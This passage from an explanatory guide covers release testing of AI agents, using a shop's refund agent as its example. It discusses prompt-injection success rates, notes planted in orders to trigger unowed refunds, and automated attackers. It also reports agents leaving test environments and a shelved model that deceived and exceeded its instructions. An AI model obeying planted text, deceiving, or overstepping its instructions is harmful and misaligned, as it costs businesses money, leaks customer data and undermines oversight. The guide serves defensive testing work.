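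Attacks that have succeeded against strong models therefore make the best starting set for testers. If the shop's agent runs on a cheaper model, testers will learn less from attacks collected from other cheap models.

However, successful attacks don't reliably transfer to other models. They didn't even work every time when repeated on the same model. For the more robust Claude and GPT models, repeating a successful attack worked at least half the time.

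### Fixed tests flatter a defence

Gray Swan's fixed attacks against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time on the first attempt and 4.8% of the time within 15 attempts. An older version of the automated coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against the same model. The stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts and at least once in all 40 scenarios.

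The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% is the fairest of these comparisons because the model and the 40 coding scenarios stayed the same and only the attacker improved. The fixed set covers other kinds of task, so its figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's setup highly permissive, since that attacker had trained on the test scenarios, but plans to use the setup as its main coding benchmark.

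The pattern extends beyond one company. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past several defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Defences that pass a fixed test have usually done much worse against attackers who know about them and can keep trying.

The best results above may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the filter. Dingeto and Leeney tested AgentRedGuard by replaying the same attacks with the filter on, so the attacker had no chance to work around it. They explain that the attacks share surface features, such as certain labels and web domains, which a small classifier can learn. An attacker who knew this could avoid those features. The attacker in their tests did adapt to the agent, and its success rate was about 8 points higher than with simple retries, but the experiment was too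 small to rule out chance.

The zero success rate in Anthropic's browsing test calls for similar caution. Auto mode stopped all 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, but the attacks were not designed to beat auto mode. Testers had developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then ran them on newer ones.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need defences in the surrounding system as well as better-trained models. The shop's ownership check is one such defence, because a planted note cannot change who placed an order, however it is worded.

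### Are the rates too high or too low?

Published rates probably exaggerate the danger. Contestants in 2026 could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A real outsider would first have to find out which tools the agent has and what its user is doing. Anthropic's automated attackers had 200 tries at each scenario, while a customer who placed 200 orders with strange notes would probably attract attention. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and TechRepublic stresses that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a real breach.

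The test agents also lacked many of the controls a business would add, such as ownership checks and staff approval.

Other features of the tests lower the success rates. Anyone could enter the competitions, so the averages include many clumsy attempts. In 2026, a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and a real attacker may be as skilled as they were. The prize fund was $40,000, which is less than some attacks on a company could earn. Contestants chose which attempts to submit for judging, and unsubmitted attempts counted as failures.

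That competition also gave the attacker only one turn, so it left out attacks that build up over a long conversation, which Microsoft's red team found very effective. It didn't cover false notes saved in an agent's memory either. The "upper bound" therefore applies only to the attacks tested.

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. The attacker doesn't need to know which agents are vulnerable, and a success rate that sounds negligible for one agent may be enough for someone attacking thousands.

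For the refund agent, the attacker's position is somewhere between these cases. The potential gain is small, but automated attackers like PIMiner are fairly cheap to train, and a customer could practise on their own copy of the agent before placing an order. A published rate can help the shop choose between models that went through the same test. To estimate its losses, the shop needs to test its own refund tool with notes written by someone trying to get the chair for free.

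## Deciding whether the testing is enough for release

Suppose the shop's testers run the agent 300 times on orders with planted notes, and it never refunds the chair. An agent that fails once in 200 runs on average would still have about a 22% chance of passing all 300. Before release, someone has to work out how much risk remains after a clean result and whether the shop can accept it.

### What a clean result supports

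Let p be the agent's chance of failing in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives what statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n test runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of getting 300 clean runs would be less than 5%. The true rate could also be far below 1%, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to tell whether it is.

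One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. After fixing a fault, developers have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent. They also shouldn't keep repeating the whole test until they get a run of 300 with no failures. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing each 300-run test, and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

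Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what fails. If the shop handles 20,000 complaints a year and the agent refunds the wrong item in 1% of them, at an average cost of 140 dollars per mistake, the shop loses 28,000 dollars a year. It might accept that, especially if its staff make as many mistakes.

Against an attacker, 1% is a much worse number. At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

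1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

That chance stays below 5% only if the rate per attempt is under about 0.05%, and supporting that claim takes roughly 5,800 clean runs. Limiting the number of attempts takes less work. For instance, the shop could send a customer's complaints to staff once the agent has tried to make a forbidden refund on that customer's orders.

### When the runs aren't independent

These formulas assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of failure. Test notes often break this assumption because testers write many of them from one template. Suppose the 300 notes come from 30 templates with ten wordings each. If the agent reacts the same way to every wording of a template, the 300 runs are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is about 10%. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics gives 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 effective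 runs and a bound of about 5.5%.

Attackers who learn are a more serious problem, because each failure helps them write the next attempt. If their chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure, they have about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with about 10% if the chance stays at 1%. The size of that rise is invented, but real attackers do improve. Gray Swan's automated coding attacker rarely beat Claude Opus 5 at first but nearly always did after further training, so a bound calculated from its early runs would have become useless.

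An attacker also concentrates on the weakest scenario, so an average over all scenarios understates the danger. Once a note works, they can put it on every order they place or share it with other people, so the shop can suffer many losses at once.

The shop should therefore state which attacks its bound applies to. The data can support the claim "No failures in 300 runs with our fixed set of notes." For the automated attacker, it makes more sense to report how many scenarios it succeeded in and how many attempts it needed.

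### Finding situations the tests left out

More runs lower the bound only for situations the tests include. If every test order contains one lamp, no number of runs will show what the agent does when an order contains two and only one is broken.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much existing safety benchmarks miss. Their system, SafeAudit, generates new tests and then has to decide which are really new, since two differently worded tests can expose the same weakness. It counts a test as uncovered if rules that prevent every failure in the old benchmark don't prevent this one. The method has five steps:

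1. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and lists realistic sequences of calls, each with a step where something could go wrong.
2. The model turns each sequence into specific requests, varying the user's role and how much the user leaves to the agent.
3. For each case in an existing benchmark, a model writes a rule beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" that would prevent the failure. An algorithm and a human reviewer then cut these down to a short list.
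4. The agent attempts the new requests while SafeAudit adds the rules to its prompt one at a time. After each rule, SafeAudit drops the cases that a judging model now considers safe.
5. The cases still unsafe at the end, divided by all the new cases, give the uncovered rate.

In one example, a user asks an agent to forward financial results to the billing head. The contact search returns two people, one of them an outside contractor, and the agent sends the file to whichever is listed first. Nobody is attacking the agent, and most of SafeAudit's users have harmless or ambiguous intentions.

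The researchers took four environments, such as email or travel, from each of three benchmarks and generated 500 new cases for each environment. The table gives the lowest and highest uncovered rates among each benchmark's four environments.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.8–69.6% | 52.2–63.2% | 11.0–27.8% |
| AgentHarm | 12.8–18.6% | 6.4–10.4% | 12.2–19.6% |
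| ToolSafety | 41.6–78.0% | 5.6–30.2% | 10.2–34.6% |

The paper's summary puts the uncovered share at more than 20%, which is true on average, but only 19 of the 36 model-environment combinations exceed 20%, and none of the AgentHarm ones do. With five newer models on Agent-SafetyBench, the rates ranged from 6.6–13.4% for GPT-5 to 27.8–46.4% for Qwen3-32B. The benchmark was the same for all five, so the uncovered rate partly measures how well a model applies a rule to cases the rule doesn't quite describe.

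The prompt that generates the sequences specifies failures that simple rules won't block, so a high rate is partly a result of the method and doesn't estimate how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use. An unsafe case may also survive because the agent ignored a rule in its prompt, even though a check in code might have stopped the same call.

The judge adds further uncertainty. The main judge, a small fine-tuned model, is right 91.5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1, the uncovered rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% for email but rose from 37.8% to 43.6% for banking. Errors can also accumulate over repeated rounds, because SafeAudit drops a case the first time the judge calls it safe. If the judge wrongly passed unsafe cases 8.5% of the time and its errors were independent, only about a third of unsafe cases would remain after 12 rounds (0.915^12 ≈ 0.34),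 and the reported rate would be too low. If the judge instead called the same harmless cases unsafe in every round, those cases would never be dropped, and the reported rate would be too high.

The comparison with simpler methods is more reliable because every method was tested with the same judge and the same rules. In all 36 combinations, listing call sequences first produced a higher uncovered rate than asking a model directly for unsafe scenarios. A team that wants a model to suggest tests should therefore have it list sequences of tool calls first.

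SafeAudit classifies failures by how the fault enters (ambiguity, stale information, missing information, the wrong field or misplaced trust) and where (fetching data, filling in arguments, acting or checking afterwards). The shop can also sort its existing tests into these 20 combinations and look for empty ones. For example, information might be stale at the point of action because staff refunded the lamp by phone while the customer was still chatting with the agent. A check might be missing afterwards if the agent emails a confirmation without looking at whether the refund went through.

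SafeAudit's uncovered rate levels off as it generates more cases, but this may only mean that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of cases. SafeAudit doesn't claim that any test set can be complete.

### A release gate for the refund agent

A release gate is a written list of conditions that the agent must meet before release. The shop should settle the conditions before it runs the tests, because a team with a launch date can usually find a reason to excuse a result it has already seen. For the refund agent, a small gate might look like this:

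| Failure | Can the shop undo it? | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on another customer's order | Sometimes | Direct calls to the refund tool | No failures |
| Customer data emailed to a stranger | No | Direct calls to `send_email`, then 1,000 attacked runs | No failures |
| Unowed refund caused by a planted note | Sometimes | 600 runs with varied notes, then an automated attacker | None in the 600, and the attacker wins at most 1 of 30 scenarios |
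| Wrong item refunded by mistake | Sometimes | 1,000 ordinary complaints | At most 4 |
| Owed refund refused | Yes, staff can pay it | The same 1,000 complaints | At most 20 |

The first two rows are hard failures, so a single case blocks the release. After a thousand clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which is too high for leaks the shop can never reverse. The table therefore puts direct calls first. If `send_email` can send only to the address on file, testers can check that rule exactly, and it holds whatever the model does.

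The other rows allow some failures because the losses are limited. Four wrong refunds in 1,000 runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.9%, just under the 1% that would cost the shop 28,000 dollars a year. Twenty refused refunds put the upper bound at about 2.9%. The limit for refused refunds can be looser because an annoyed customer can ask a person to look again.

A strict gate also rejects some good agents. If the true rate of wrong refunds is 0.4%, the agent will make more than four mistakes in about 37% of such tests. If the rate is 0.2%, that falls to about 5%. The shop can reduce these false rejections by running more complaints and raising the permitted number of mistakes accordingly, as long as it sets both numbers before testing.

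The shop should turn every confirmed finding into a regression test, which it runs before each later release. One run is often too few. If a note worked on the old agent 20% of the time, 14 clean runs give 95% confidence that the same weakness hasn't returned. If it worked 2% of the time, the same confidence takes 149 clean runs. When the fix is in code, one direct call to the tool is enough to test it.

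A regression test shows that the old note no longer works, but the fix may have blocked only its wording. Testers should therefore write, say, 40 variants of each successful note, give the developers 20 to work with and keep the rest hidden until the fix is ready. If the agent resists the first 20 but fails on several of the hidden ones, the developers have blocked the examples they saw without fixing the underlying weakness. Once the developers have studied those failures, the testers need to write new hidden variants.

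After the agent passes, the shop can release it in stages to limit the damage from whatever the tests missed. It might begin with a few customers, refunds of up to $50 and staff approval for every payment. If staff check the first 600 refunds and find no mistakes, the shop can apply the 3/n formula to real complaints, raise the limit and require fewer approvals. The early stage is much weaker evidence about attacks, since attackers may not have noticed the agent yet or may be waiting for larger refunds.

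### What to test again after a change

Test results apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Changing any part makes some of them out of date:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | Everything that depends on the model's choices | Ordinary complaints, abstention tests, all red-team scenarios and a fresh automated attack |
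| Prompt | Which tools the agent picks and how it treats planted text | Ordinary complaints, regression tests and the attacks behind every hard failure |
| Tool definition | Which calls the model writes, including calls to other tools | Schema examples, contract tests and complaints that involve any tool |
| Permissions | How much harm an attempted call can do | Direct permission tests and every scenario in which the system blocked a call |
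| Connected server | What the tools do and what text they return | Definition check, contract tests and attacks through that server's results |

A new model doesn't affect the direct permission tests, because they never involved a model, but a changed permission affects them first. The shop may also be able to reuse old traces instead of running the agent again. In the 100 red-team runs described earlier, staff rejected 12 chair refunds because each would have brought the order's total to 220 dollars. If the shop raised its approval threshold from 200 to 250 dollars, all 12 would go through, and the attack's success rate among runs where the agent read the note would rise from about 7% to 20%.

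Some changes reach the shop without notice. Pinning tool definitions catches some of them. If the model's provider offers fixed versions, the shop should use one and test the next before switching. A small set of nightly tests, with a few ordinary complaints and the worst known attacks, will catch some of the rest.

### Binding law

The strictest testing duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must test these systems before putting them on the market, against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance, which amounts to a legal requirement for a release gate. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters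 Into Force* (2026). An agent that refunds lamps probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that decides who can buy on credit might be.

The Act also requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but that duty falls on their developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act likewise applies to developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. The framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outside users, but it also covers some that the company uses only internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its report on a model if further training changes what the model can do or new integrations raise the risk. Those triggers resemble the first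 and last rows of the table above.

Courts may add to these duties. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents left their test environments, and is seeking a court order requiring safeguards. The shop doesn't face this legal risk, but its ordinary privacy and consumer-rights duties apply whether a person or an agent handles the complaint.

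### Official guidance

In the United States, most of the official material on testing agents is voluntary. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, led by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). Part of the initiative covers how to test agents' performance, resilience and security. The law firm Pillsbury expects the work could eventually influence procurement rules and how companies vet suppliers, so a developer might first encounter it in a customer's contract.

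NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and notes that some may also suit companies that deploy them. It recommends giving agents only the access their task needs, and having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. Recent NIST documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI".

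The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. It excludes actions caused by planted text, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. A refund the agent issues without any instruction could therefore count, but the chair refund, caused by planted text, wouldn't. The shop needs to test for both, and it can also use the agencies' idea of scoring near-misses. If only staff approval stopped a forbidden refund, the shop should count the attempt in its release decision, even though no money left the shop.

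NIST is still drafting much of the rest:

- **Agent identity:** Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continues a NIST blog series on how systems should identify and authorise agents.
- **Attacks on agents:** On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.
- **Risk management:** A month later, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, which many companies already use.

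None of these drafts gives the shop a failure rate it must meet.

### OpenAI's own release reviews

Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a safety review when a model moves from research to employee use, and another when it moves from employee use to public release. EconoTimes reports that before employees can use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, examines alerts from internal use, and has outside parties test its most capable models.

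Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, deceived more than earlier models and was more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson approves of the decision but objects that a private company made it. The shop has a small version of this problem if the manager who promised a launch date also decides whether the agent has passed, so somebody else should make that decision.

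OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but says that AI models are hard to analyse as rigorously as systems in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

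A refund agent is a much easier subject, and the shop could fit its case on two pages. To argue that the agent can't leak an address by email, for example, the shop would cite the rule that limits `send_email` to the address on file, the direct tests of that rule, and a list of the other tools that can send anything out of the shop. A reviewer can then look for tools missing from the list.
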